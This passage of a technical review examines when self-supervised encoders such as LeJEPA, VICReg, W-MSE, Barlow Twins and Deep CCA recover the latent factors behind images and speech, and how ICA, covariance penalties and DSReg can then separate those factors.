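To test the converse, Klindt and colleagues varied the factors' distribution from heavy-tailed through Gaussian to nearly uniform. SIGReg, VICReg and InfoNCE all recovered Gaussian factors best. With heavy-tailed factors, VICReg's scores fell sharply, while SIGReg and InfoNCE still did well over a wider range. SIGReg did so even though its Gaussian constraint rules out exact linear recovery of heavy-tailed factors. A heavy-tailed factor transformed to be Gaussian can still be a nearly linear function of the original.

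The pixel-based test used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints, whose angles were the factors. With Gaussian angles, LeJEPA's $R^2$ rose from 67% at a correlation of 0.3 to 95% at 0.9. In the second dataset, a trained controller moved the arm towards targets. For consecutive frames, the $R^2$ was 71% for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist. At the best spacing, eight frames, it was 80% for the shoulder and 78% for the wrist. These movements violated several assumptions, since the angles were not Gaussian and the two joints had different correlations, so the drop cannot be attributed to the distribution alone. The test did not include a VICReg baseline.

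Recovering the joint angles up to rotation was useful for planning. A rotation preserves straight lines, so a straight path between two representations should correspond to a straight path between joint angles. For 30 pairs of start and goal positions, paths planned with the Gaussian-trained encoder were about as short as those planned with the true angles. The encoder trained on the controller's movements gave longer paths.

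In a further experiment, Klindt and colleagues varied the number of outputs. With eight factors and four outputs, LeJEPA recovered about half of the factors' variance, as it would if it kept four directions intact. With 16 outputs, the $R^2$ was 98.9%. The number of factors also showed up in the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the output covariance matrix, through

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

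This effective number of dimensions matched the number of outputs up to eight, then stayed at eight with 12 or 16 outputs. In a second test with two factors, it kept growing as outputs were added, but it first fell below the number of outputs when there were three. A user could therefore add outputs until the two numbers differ.

### What happens on photographs

On photographs, Klindt and colleagues could test only whether a linear classifier could predict human annotations, such as pose, colour and background, from a network's outputs. Averaged over nine annotations, LeJEPA scored 67.7%, compared with 62.8% for iBOT and 58.9% for DINO, two methods that train a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself. Chance was 50%. LeJEPA's outputs were close to Gaussian, but their measured distance from a Gaussian distribution was more than 100 times what sampling noise would produce.

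Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg cannot reach its target in practice and that the target is too strict. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but LeJEPA's agreement term makes them dependent. Their alternative, PolarReg, controls the distributions of length and direction separately, without requiring them to be independent. On ImageNet it matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs.

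This conflict would not arise under the recovery theorem's assumptions, because the linear solution has the best agreement of any white representation and is also Gaussian. A conflict on photographs therefore suggests that their factors and augmentations do not satisfy those assumptions. PolarReg's faster training is evidence about classification and does not show whether the method recovers the factors.

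### Matching the relation between views

LeJEPA specifies the distribution of a single representation, but it does not specify how paired representations should be related beyond being close. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, instead start from a model $P(z,z')$ of the pair. Training makes the encoder's outputs follow this model by maximising

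$$\mathbb{E}\log P(z,z') + H(z,z'),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term rewards agreement with the model and the second prevents collapse. This expression is at most zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. Many existing methods, including VICReg, use $H(z)+H(z')$ in place of the joint entropy, which also rewards mutual information between the views.

| Method | Model of one representation | Model of its partner | Entropy estimate |
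|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Flat | Gaussian centred on the first | Log-determinant of the covariance |
| SimCLR | Uniform on a sphere | Concentrated around the first | Kernel density |
| BYOL | Taken from the data | Concentrated around the first | Implicit in the predictor |

For VICReg, this gives the objective

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\|z-z'\|^2 + \log\det\Sigma_z,$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets the balance between the terms. VICReg's own variance and covariance penalties resemble an expansion of the log-determinant for weakly correlated outputs, which breaks down when outputs become copies of one another.

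Mikulasch and Zenke also prove affine recovery for predictive models. As in their theorem from the previous section, the prediction errors can be Gaussian with a fixed covariance matrix, and the learned model must have the same form. But here the encoder must be invertible on the data, and the predictions must cover the whole latent space. The factors need not be Gaussian, and the predictor can be nonlinear.

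This theorem holds without first-order dominance. Gaussian factors with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 have Gaussian prediction errors, and a learned predictor can fit a different correlation for each factor. Replacing the weak factor with a nonlinear function of the strong one would leave a mismatch with the model, even if it improved agreement.

The theorem does not extend to VICReg, which uses a fixed model where $z'$ is centred on $z$ with the same error variance in every direction. If a Gaussian factor has correlation $\rho$ across the views and value $s$ in the first view, its expected value in the second is $\rho s$, not $s$. Rescaling both views equally does not change this.

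Mikulasch and Zenke simulated a dot that followed nonlinear dynamics with Gaussian noise, distorted its position with a swirl, and trained a predictive model on the resulting images. The model recovered the dot's two coordinates with an $R^2$ of 94%. A version with BYOL's implicit entropy estimate recovered them only approximately.

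## Which factors survive in VICReg, W-MSE and Barlow Twins image encoders

The true factors behind photographs of faces are unknown, but people can label each face as smiling or blond and then test whether a linear regression predicts the label from the representation. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) try to explain why some labels can be predicted this way and others can't.

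### Ranking features by stability

Two augmented copies of a photograph share some features and differ in others. The theory ranks functions of an image by how strongly they correlate between the copies. This gives a list of white functions $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$, where $\psi_j$ has correlation $\lambda_j$ with itself across the copies. The correlations $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \cdots$ form the spectrum and are the canonical correlations between two views made by the same random augmentation.

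The ideal W-MSE encoder with $r$ outputs, exact whitening and plain squared distance keeps the first $r$ functions, up to a rotation. The proof applies the budget argument from the CCA theorem to functions of images instead of functions of factors. It doesn't require Gaussian factors or first-order dominance, because it doesn't have to show that the functions are linear in the factors.

Labels enter only after training. If $Y$ is 1 for half the faces and −1 for the rest, the theory predicts how much of it survives from

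$$B_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j^2, \qquad \beta_j = \mathbb{E}[\,Y\,\psi_j(x)\,].$$

Luthra and colleagues call $B_r$ the captured posterior energy. It equals the $R^2$ of a linear regression of the label on the representation, because the functions are white and the label has variance one.

### A smile and a hair colour

Suppose a face has only three features, which are independent and evenly split: glasses or none, smiling or not, and blond or dark hair. Augmentation reverses the apparent value of the glasses in 2% of views, the smile in 5% and the hair colour in 40%. A feature that flips with probability $q$ has correlation $(1-2q)^2$ between two views, which gives this ranking:

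| Rank | Function | Correlation across views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glasses | 0.92 |
| 2 | Smile | 0.81 |
| 3 | Glasses × smile | 0.75 |
| 4 | Hair colour | 0.04 |

An encoder with three outputs captures 0.81 of the smile label, which is all that can be recovered from a single augmented view. It captures none of the hair colour, because the third output encodes the product of the two stable features instead, as in the CCA examples that violate dominance. A fourth output would capture hair colour, but its $B$ on augmented views would be only 0.04.

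On an undistorted photograph, however, that fourth output would show the hair colour exactly. Luthra and colleagues learn the spectrum from augmented faces but test the labels on clean ones, so an attribute that augmentation almost destroys can still score highly if the encoder has an output available for it.

### Five encoders and three datasets

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and each photograph is labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Luthra and colleagues trained W-MSE and VICReg on it from scratch, using crops, flips, blur and colour changes. They also used three public encoders that other groups had trained on ImageNet: VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA, which learns to predict the representation of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts.

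| Encoder | Trained on | Tested on | Features | Stable directions on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-MSE | CelebA | CelebA | 2,048 | 946 |
| VICReg | CelebA | CelebA | 2,048 | 2,046 |
| VICReg | ImageNet | CelebA, dSprites, 3DShapes | 2,048 | 763 |
| Barlow Twins | ImageNet | CelebA, dSprites, 3DShapes | 2,048 | 806 |
| I-JEPA | ImageNet | CelebA, dSprites, 3DShapes | 1,280 | 263 |

dSprites and 3DShapes are computer-generated images of simple shapes, each with six known factors. None of the five encoders trained on them. Luthra and colleagues turned selected factors into two-way labels by setting a threshold, and they removed many intermediate values first. For example, they kept only the four most extreme sizes, which makes "large or small" an easier question.

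The true spectrum covers every function of an image, so it cannot be computed. Instead, Luthra and colleagues pass unlabelled pairs through a trained encoder and look for the most stable directions among its features. The last column of the table counts directions whose eigenvalue is at least a thousandth of the largest. This procedure can only rank what the encoder has kept, so it cannot identify what training discarded.

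### Which attributes the encoders kept

On CelebA, the best-captured attributes reached a $B_r$ close to 1 with a moderate number of directions, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. The trained encoders outperformed a randomly initialised one over a wide range of $r$. Luthra and colleagues plot only averages for the 1, 5 and 10 best-captured attributes and for all 40, so readers can't tell which attributes were captured worst. They report the same overall pattern for dSprites and 3DShapes, again with large differences between labels.

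The most detailed numbers concern W-MSE and CelebA's male/female label. They come from a bound on the error of a simple classifier, which averages the representations of $m$ labelled faces per class and assigns a new face to the nearer average:

$$\text{error} \le 1 - B_r + \frac{r - B_r}{m} + \frac{1-B_r}{1-B_r+2mB_r}.$$

The bound is 49.0% with one example per class, 25.3% with five and 16.1% with 500. With one example, the bound can be below 100% only if $r=1$, so we can solve for $B_1$ and find that the single most stable direction in the W-MSE encoder explains about 81% of the variance in this label. With more directions, this rises to at least 83.9%, since $1-B_r$ cannot exceed the bound of 16.1%.

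### How well prediction matched measurement

Luthra and colleagues made two main checks. The first measured how much faces of the same class vary along the line between the two class averages. This variation, divided by the squared distance between the averages, should equal $(1-B_r)/(2B_r)$. They estimated $B_r$ on one half of the training images and measured the variation on the other half. The predicted and measured values agreed closely over more than two orders of magnitude.

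That agreement shows only that the estimates carry over from one half of the images to the other. The formula is an algebraic identity that holds for any white representation, however the encoder was trained, so the agreement doesn't show that training selects the most stable functions.

The second, more informative check compares the $B$ of all the encoder's features with the $B$ of the stable directions alone. For the encoders trained on ImageNet, the median difference across attributes was below 0.05 in every model, although the stable directions made up only 21% to 39% of the total. Most of the information in these encoders about the 40 attributes therefore lies in their more stable directions.

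The match was nearly exact for the two encoders trained on CelebA. Luthra and colleagues expected this because, they say, the stable directions span nearly the whole space. That explanation fits VICReg, which has 2,046 stable directions out of 2,048, but it fits W-MSE less clearly, which has 946.

$B$ can also be too high when there are many directions, because the regression is fitted and scored on the same images. For 14 of the 40 attributes, one class covers less than 10% of the faces, so balancing the classes leaves at most about 16,300 images in the half used for estimation. With that many images, 2,046 directions would give a $B$ of about 0.13 even for a label unrelated to the image.

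The tests on dSprites and 3DShapes do not measure the effect of augmentation. Both "views" are the same image, resized and normalised in the same way, so every feature is identical in both views and the features cannot be ranked by stability.

### Whether VICReg and W-MSE differed

Luthra and colleagues report the same qualitative pattern for VICReg and W-MSE on CelebA and do not claim that either keeps more attributes. Han and colleagues, however, found that W-MSE recovered the factors far better than VICReg did on the rendered images of 3DIdent.

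The two results are compatible. Han and colleagues scored the outputs the loss applies to, whereas the CelebA tests use an earlier layer, the backbone, which can retain factors that the final outputs lose. CelebA also has only yes-or-no labels. W-MSE was trained with 128 final outputs and batches of 512, and VICReg with 2,048 outputs, batches of 1,024 and a different learning rate, so even a clear gap between them would have been hard to attribute to whitening.

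An appendix by Luthra and colleagues might seem to clear soft penalties of blame. It replaces exact whitening with a penalty of strength $\gamma$ and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,z^\top z'\,] - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\Sigma_z - I\|_F^2 .$$

The optimum keeps the same $r$ functions as exact whitening and gives the $j$-th one a variance of $1+\lambda_j/\gamma$. This variance is always positive, so no function disappears, however weak the penalty. In the earlier two-factor example, this objective would keep both factors, while VICReg at its published weights copies the stronger one.

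The appendix describes its objective as related to Barlow Twins and VICReg, but its guarantee does not apply to either. Under the appendix's objective, giving variance to one direction does not reduce the variance available to the others, and any direction with a positive correlation raises the reward. VICReg instead minimises the squared distance between views, which penalises variance, so the total is limited and giving more to one direction leaves less for the others.

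### Changing the strength of augmentation

The most direct test of the theory would be to change the augmentations and see which attributes disappear. Luthra and colleagues used the same set of augmentations for both encoders they trained, but Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) varied them in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, where they trained the contrastive method SimCLR on a coloured version of dSprites. The table gives the $R^2$ for content, which the augmentations do not change, and for style, which they do.

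| Augmentation | Content | Style, standard loss | Style, more weight on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 75% | 8% |
| Medium | 100% | 74% | 5% |
| Strong | 100% | 38% | 4% |

Content survived in every setting. Strong augmentation removed about half of the style information that weak augmentation left, but the weight on agreement had a larger effect. When Eastwood and colleagues raised this weight until the paired outputs almost matched, even weak augmentation removed nearly all the style information, while content stayed at 100%.

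### Why reading out an attribute is a weaker test

An encoder can keep a label and lose every other factor. It can also score perfectly on a label without fully recovering the factor behind it. Suppose a factor $s$ is a standard Gaussian and the label is its sign. An encoder that outputs only the sign has a label score $B$ of 1, but a linear regression on its output recovers $s$ with an $R^2$ of only 0.64. An encoder that outputs $s$ itself recovers the factor perfectly but has a $B$ of 0.64, so $B$ ranks it below the encoder that recovers less of the factor.

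Testing several labels together helps a little. Luthra and colleagues examined 1,646 sets of three CelebA attributes for each encoder. The better the encoder captured the three attributes, the closer their directions were to perpendicular, as their theory predicts for nearly uncorrelated attributes. A linear map could separate attributes with perpendicular directions, but those directions need not line up with the encoder's own coordinates. CelebA's 40 labels also leave most of a 2,048-dimensional representation unexamined.

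*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with other encoders, including the self-supervised DINO family and CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. On CelebA and on synthetic drawings with known factors, the representations of pretrained encoders aligned with the factors much better than those of randomly initialised ones, but even the best encoders reached only about a third of the maximum score.

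### Scores for separate factors

No published study seems to apply DCI, or a similar score, to Barlow Twins, VICReg and a CCA encoder on the same benchmark. The closest is *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022), which includes Barlow Twins but neither of the other two.

That study also shows why DCI is a poor choice for wide representations. On dSprites, an untrained encoder with 1,000 outputs had a DCI disentanglement of 19.8 out of 100, higher than the 12.3 of a trained model with ten outputs. The decision trees behind DCI rely on only a few outputs, so a mixed representation can look well separated. The study replaces DCI with MED, which keeps the entropy formula but measures importance by the mutual information between each output and each factor. Under MED, the untrained encoder scored 3.8 and the trained model 14.7.

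The next table gives MED scores for encoders trained on each dataset. SimSiam is a simpler method related to BYOL, MoCo is contrastive, and β-VAE learns to reconstruct images from a small set of variables that it encourages to be independent.

| Method | Outputs | dSprites | 3DShapes | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 1,000 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| BYOL | 1,000 | 31.3 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| SimSiam | 1,000 | 26.5 | 12.3 | 5.3 |
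| MoCo | 1,000 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| β-VAE | 10 (128 on CelebA) | 32.6 | 52.5 | 3.3 |

On dSprites, Barlow Twins scores barely above the untrained encoder. Keeping only the two best-separated outputs for each factor raises its score to 21.7 on dSprites and 20.0 on 3DShapes, but choosing those outputs requires knowing the true factors. As with DCI, the score can be low even when a linear regression recovers every factor. For example, *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) found that its self-supervised baselines recovered the factors well on 3DIdent but left them mixed.

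### Barlow Twins on speech

In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning of Speech Representation via Invariance and Redundancy Reduction*, Brima, Krumnack and colleagues (2024) tested Barlow Twins on speech recordings. They trained ten versions, varying the dataset and the number of outputs (from 16 to 2,048), and measured how well each separated the speaker's accent, identity and gender.

| Score | What it measures | Range over the ten models |
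|---|---|---|
| MIG | Gap in mutual information between a factor's two most informative outputs | 0.003–0.020 |
| SAP | The same kind of gap, for predictive accuracy | 0.003–0.037 |
| DCIMIG | Several aspects of separation in one number | 0.008–0.016 |
| JEMMIG | As MIG, but also counts what else the best output encodes | 0.109–0.294 |
| Modularity | Whether each output relates to only one factor | 0.619–0.707 |

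Training brought the cross-correlation matrix between views close to the identity, the loss's target, for a model with 128 outputs. The factors were also easy to predict from the representations. On a separate set of recordings, a classifier using one model's representation identified the speaker's gender with 90.2% accuracy and the speaker with 84.9%. Yet the same model's mutual information gap (MIG) was only 0.007. Brima and colleagues conclude that agreement between views and decorrelation of outputs are not enough to separate the factors.

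The low MIG and SAP scores may also be due to the number of outputs, since several outputs can encode the same factor. If half the outputs copied one factor and half copied another, the factors would be perfectly separated, but MIG would be zero because the two outputs most informative about each factor would tie. The number of outputs cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the model with 16 outputs had a MIG of only 0.004.

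The modularity scores look better but are hard to interpret, because Brima and colleagues did not score an untrained encoder or a rival method. The three factors also overlap. A speaker's identity largely determines their gender and accent, so even in an ideal encoder, an output that encodes identity would also carry information about the other two.

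## From a rotated representation to separate factors

Deep CCA can recover the factors with an $R^2$ of 99% even if no single output represents the mug's position. Its theorem guarantees recovery only up to an unknown rotation, so every output may mix position with brightness. Regression can undo this mixing if labels are available. Otherwise, identifying the axes that match individual factors requires something other than correlation within a view.

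### When a rotation leaves a trace

Let position $s_1$ and brightness $s_2$ be independent, with mean zero and variance one, and rotate them by an angle $\theta$:

$$y_1 = \cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2, \qquad y_2 = -\sin\theta\, s_1 + \cos\theta\, s_2.$$

The covariance of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is zero at every angle, so decorrelation cannot determine the angle. If the factors are Gaussian, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are also independent at every angle, so no test on the outputs for a single view can find the axes.

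Now suppose the mug is either on the left or on the right, and the lamp is either off or on. Each factor is −1 or 1 with equal probability. After a rotation of 45°, the outputs are still uncorrelated, but one of them is zero exactly when the other is not. Someone who sees only the outputs can detect this dependence and rotate the axes until it disappears.

Independent component analysis (ICA) works this way. Many versions look for the least Gaussian directions, since mixing independent variables tends to bring them closer to a Gaussian. One measure is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean zero and variance one is its average fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian. If both factors have excess kurtosis $\kappa$, then $y_1$ has

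$$\kappa\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta).$$

The excess kurtosis of the two-valued factors is −2 along the true axes and −1 at 45°. Comon proved in 1994 that ICA can recover independent factors from a linear mixture, up to order and scale, if at most one factor is Gaussian.

Pairs of views can also help separate the factors, even Gaussian ones, if some factors are more stable across views than others. If two factors have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 across the views, then in their 45° mixtures, $y_1$ in one view and $y_2$ in the other have a correlation of magnitude 0.1. Linear CCA on the trained outputs removes such cross-correlations and so finds the factors, up to sign. This does not work when the factors' correlations are equal, and it gives the wrong directions when the factors do not change independently. In Han and colleagues' Gaussian data, for example, the canonical directions are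 mixtures of the factors.

### The conflict over Gaussian factors

Gaussian factors help the encoder recover the factors up to a rotation, but they also prevent ICA from removing that rotation. This conflict is strongest for LeJEPA, because its loss pushes the outputs towards an isotropic Gaussian whatever distribution the factors have, and rotating an exactly isotropic Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged.

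Deep CCA is more compatible with ICA, because whitening does not change the shape of the distribution. Han and colleagues' extended theorem covers independent gamma factors. The factors in their experiment have an excess kurtosis of 2, compared with 1 for an equal mixture of two of them, so ICA should be able to separate them after Deep CCA has recovered them up to a rotation. There seems to be no published test of this. Some contrastive losses avoid the extra ICA step by using non-Gaussian changes between the views to find the axes during training.

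### Decorrelation after a nonlinear projector

Users of VICReg and Barlow Twins normally discard the projector after training and keep the features it takes as input. *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* (Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) argues that penalising covariances in the projector's output makes these features pairwise independent, a stronger property than decorrelation.

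Two variables are independent if every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other, and a nonlinear projector computes many such functions. Suppose it applies the same functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_L$ to each feature $u_i$ separately. For each pair of features, the covariance penalty then contains

$$\sum_{a,b} \operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_a(u_i),\,\phi_b(u_j)\right]^2 .$$

This sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) for the kernel $k(u,v)=\sum_a \phi_a(u)\phi_a(v)$. If the kernel is universal, meaning that combinations of its functions can approximate any continuous function, HSIC is zero only when the two features are independent. In the white parabola, for example, the features $c_1$ and $(c_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ are uncorrelated, but a projector that squares $c_1$ produces an output that correlates perfectly with the second feature.

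A finite projector only approximates a universal kernel, and the approximation improves with width. Real projectors also mix the features in their linear layers. Mialon and colleagues extend the argument to projectors with random weights by working backwards through the layers, which they assume are wide enough for their weight vectors to be nearly perpendicular. This step is the weakest part of the proof because it relies on a theorem of Comon's about mixtures of variables that are already independent, while the proof is meant to establish that the features are independent.

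The experiments also cast doubt on it. On ImageNet, the average HSIC was 0.48 without a projector and 0.06 with a one-layer random projector. But it was 0.63 with two layers and 0.56 with three, although the theorem covers any number of layers.

The theorem does not cover learned projectors, which VICReg and Barlow Twins normally use. Mialon and colleagues conjecture that the weights of these projectors stay close enough to their random starting values for the argument to hold approximately. For Barlow Twins, they also assume that the outputs are exactly white, which the method's soft penalty does not guarantee. They measured the dependence between features after 100 epochs of training, using small subsets of each network's 2,048 features.

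| Method | Average HSIC | Pairs that pass an independence test | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.30 | 38% | 67.8% |
| VICReg | 0.39 | 34% | 68.4% |
| SimCLR | 0.40 | 36% | 67.7% |
| DINO | 0.38 | 35% | 70.4% |
| Trained on labels | 0.20 | 33% | 78.1% |

The word "enforces" in the paper's title is too strong for the networks people actually train. VICReg's features are about as dependent as those of SimCLR and DINO, which have no covariance penalty. Barlow Twins' features are somewhat less dependent, but the network trained on labels has the lowest HSIC. Raising the weight of VICReg's covariance penalty from 2 to 12 left HSIC between 0.28 and 0.42, with no clear trend. The shares of pairs that pass the independence test are hard to interpret on their own, because the paper gives the significance level as 0.5, at which truly independent pairs would fail half the time.

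### Independent features that are not the factors

Mialon and colleagues also tested whether the penalty could perform ICA. They whitened mixtures of known sources, passed them through a linear encoder and a random projector, and trained the encoder to make the projector's outputs white. They used only one view, so the loss had no agreement term. They drew new projector weights at every step. The synthetic data had six sources and the audio data had three.

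They then repeated the test with a post-nonlinear mixture, which mixes the sources linearly and then distorts each measurement separately. The table shows how well the recovered sources correlated with the true ones. FastICA is a standard linear method, and Anica trains neural networks to find independent features.

| Method | Linear, synthetic | Linear, audio | Post-nonlinear, synthetic | Post-nonlinear, audio |
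|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening only | 0.807 | 0.988 | 0.798 | 0.905 |
| FastICA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.899 |
| Anica | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Covariance penalty, random projector | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.847 | 0.871 |

The penalty solved the linear problem, where pairwise independence is enough to identify the sources, but it did worse than whitening alone on the nonlinear audio mixture. Training the projector as well made it fail even on the linear problem, which fits poorly with the conjecture about learned projectors.

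Pairwise independence does not guarantee mutual independence. If two fair coins each give −1 or 1, their product is independent of each coin separately, but the two coins together determine it. Mutual independence would not be enough to recover the true factors either, because data from a nonlinear generator can be described by many different sets of independent variables, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed. The spiral that LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint cannot exclude is one example. Mialon and colleagues encountered this problem in early nonlinear tests. Their encoder produced features that looked mutually independent but matched the sources very poorly, so they added a decoder that had to reconstruct the mixtures.

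### Applying ICA after training

ICA can also come after training, once the encoder has undone the nonlinear part of the mixing. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that researchers often treat as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same result, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if that result also matches the true factors.

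For example, when Deep CCA has two outputs and the correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, all optimal runs agree up to a rotation but lose $s_2$.

Nelson and colleagues prove approximate versions of both properties. Suppose two networks produce the same final outputs, and the part after the representation stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. After the best rotation and shift, the two representations then differ by at most

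$$c\,\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the latent space and $c$ depends on its dimension. The bound is loose, since the square root is already 0.14 when $L$ is 0.01. A further theorem shows that whitening and ICA can reduce the remaining rotation to a change of order and sign, while keeping the error under control.

To recover the true factors, they need stronger assumptions:

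- The factors are independent and non-Gaussian.
- The generator is smooth and invertible, and nearly preserves distances between nearby scenes.
- The model is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, and it rebuilds every image perfectly.
- Its decoder also nearly preserves distances.

Composing the generator with the trained encoder then gives a map from factors to outputs that nearly preserves distances. Such a map is close to a rotation and shift, so ICA can be used to undo the rotation and separate the factors.

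A white square on a black background illustrates the condition on the generator. Moving the square sideways changes the pixels along its left and right edges, so equal small moves change the picture by equal amounts. If the square can also vary in size, the same move changes more pixels when the square is larger, so the distortion depends on the range of sizes.

In the main test, Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders and applied ICA to the learned representations. The table gives modularity, which measures how close each output comes to encoding only one factor. β-TCVAE is a variant of the β-VAE autoencoder, and QLAE restricts each output to a small set of values.

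| Method | 3DShapes | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder and ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

ICA roughly doubled modularity on 3DShapes and Falcor3D. A separate score for how much information the outputs contain stayed the same, as it should after a linear step. ICA hardly helped on MPI3D, the only dataset made of real photographs (of a robot arm). The paper describes its results as state of the art, but its appendix lists higher scores for QLAE. The researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings for every method, which would be impossible in an ordinary application.

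ICA was also useful on microscope images of cells. Nelson and colleagues took a network pretrained to fill in masked parts of an image and used its features to detect whether an experimenter had altered a gene. For the gene MTOR, the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.690 with whitened features, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation. The choice of axes therefore had a small effect on the decision trees that made the prediction.

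None of these tests used Barlow Twins, VICReg or Deep CCA. *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) is a little closer because it applies linear ICA to the features of a contrastive encoder.

### DSReg looks at which pixels each factor affects

For Gaussian factors, *DSReg* (dependency-sparsity regularisation; Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) takes the missing information from the pictures. It relies on each factor's footprint, the set of pixels that the factor affects in at least some scenes.

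Suppose a picture has 100 pixels. The lamp's brightness affects all of them, and the mug's position affects only 20. If each output holds one factor, one output affects 100 pixels and the other affects 20, for a total of 120. If both outputs mix the factors, each affects all 100, for a total of 200. DSReg chooses the rotation with the smallest total.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Recovery up to rotation.** The encoder has already recovered the whitened factors apart from a rotation. LeJEPA's theorem provides this for independent Gaussian factors with equal correlations across the views.
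- **Structural diversity.** No two factors have the same footprint. One footprint may lie entirely inside another, as the mug's does here.
- **No cancellation.** At each pixel, the factors' effects vary enough between scenes that no fixed weighted sum of them is always zero. A pixel whose value is exactly $s_1+s_2$ breaks this rule, because changing the mixture $s_1-s_2$ alone has no effect on it.

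Every rotation with the smallest total then recovers each factor separately, up to order and sign. Suppose some outputs mix several factors. Because the rotation matrix is invertible, we can assign each output a different factor from among those it contains. An output's footprint is the union of its factors' footprints, so replacing the output with its assigned factor never adds a pixel. Now take the factor with the smallest footprint among those that appear in mixtures. The output assigned to this factor also contains another factor, whose footprint is different and at least as large, so it includes a pixel outside the smallest footprint. The replacement removes that pixel, so a rotation that mixes factors cannot have the smallest total.

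Zheng and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. Train a LeJEPA encoder, whiten its outputs and freeze it.
2. Choose a sample of $m$ images as anchors.
3. For each anchor, find the images with the most similar representations, and fit a linear regression from their outputs to their pixels. The coefficients $B_a$ estimate how each pixel responds to each output. The number of neighbours must exceed the number of outputs.
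4. Find the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_{a=1}^{m}\|B_aR^\top\|_1,$$

where the norm adds up the absolute values of all the entries.

The sum of absolute values replaces the count because gradient descent cannot minimise a count. Minimising either one usually gives the same solution. A pixel that responds only to brightness has coefficients 0 and 1, and a 45° rotation raises the sum from 1 to 1.41. But if a pixel responds equally to both factors, the same rotation lowers the sum from 2 to 1.41, so minimising the sum can give a solution in which the factors are slightly mixed. The method needs no decoder network, although the regressions predict pixels from the representation.

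### How well DSReg separates the factors

The main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each factor with a different output and averages the absolute correlations of the matched pairs. Zheng and colleagues gave 3DShapes images Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.95 between views.

| Method | MCC | DCI disentanglement | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 0.640 | 0.298 | 86.1% |
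| LeJEPA and DSReg | 0.921 | 0.901 | 86.1% |
| β-VAE | 0.272 | 0.318 | 19.1% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.277 | 0.345 | 19.9% |

The two LeJEPA rows use the same encoder, so the whole improvement comes from the rotation. The comparison with the autoencoders is less fair because they trained on single images with an untuned setting. Learning the rotation alongside the encoder gave an MCC of 0.906, slightly below the 0.921 from fitting it afterwards.

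Another experiment demonstrates the problem with ICA by applying random rotations to exactly Gaussian factors and testing how well several methods undo them. FastICA had an MCC of 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 for leaving the factors rotated, while DSReg reached 0.90. An earlier sparse ICA criterion that used the same pixel regressions scored 0.76 on 3DShapes, so access to the pixels explains part of DSReg's advantage and its choice of loss explains the rest.

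The results on dSprites were much weaker. LeJEPA's linear $R^2$ was only about 53%, and no rotation can recover information that the encoder has lost. DSReg's MCC was 0.60, only slightly above the 0.57 for sparse ICA.

When two factors had identical footprints, DSReg recovered them only as a pair, as the theory predicts. The mug's horizontal and vertical positions may be such a pair, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that such factors might not occur in the real world. Footprints combine all scenes, so both positions can affect every pixel the mug can reach. The practical loss might still separate them, because in any one scene a sideways move changes the mug's left and right edges, while a vertical move changes the top and bottom. All the experiments so far use simulated or rendered data.

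### Using these methods on Barlow Twins, VICReg and CCA encoders

The table compares the conditions for recovering separate factors.

| | Random projector with a covariance penalty | ICA after training | DSReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Independent and non-Gaussian | Gaussian, if LeJEPA's theorem supplies the starting point |
| Generator | Linear | Nearly preserves distances | A different footprint for each factor, without cancellation |
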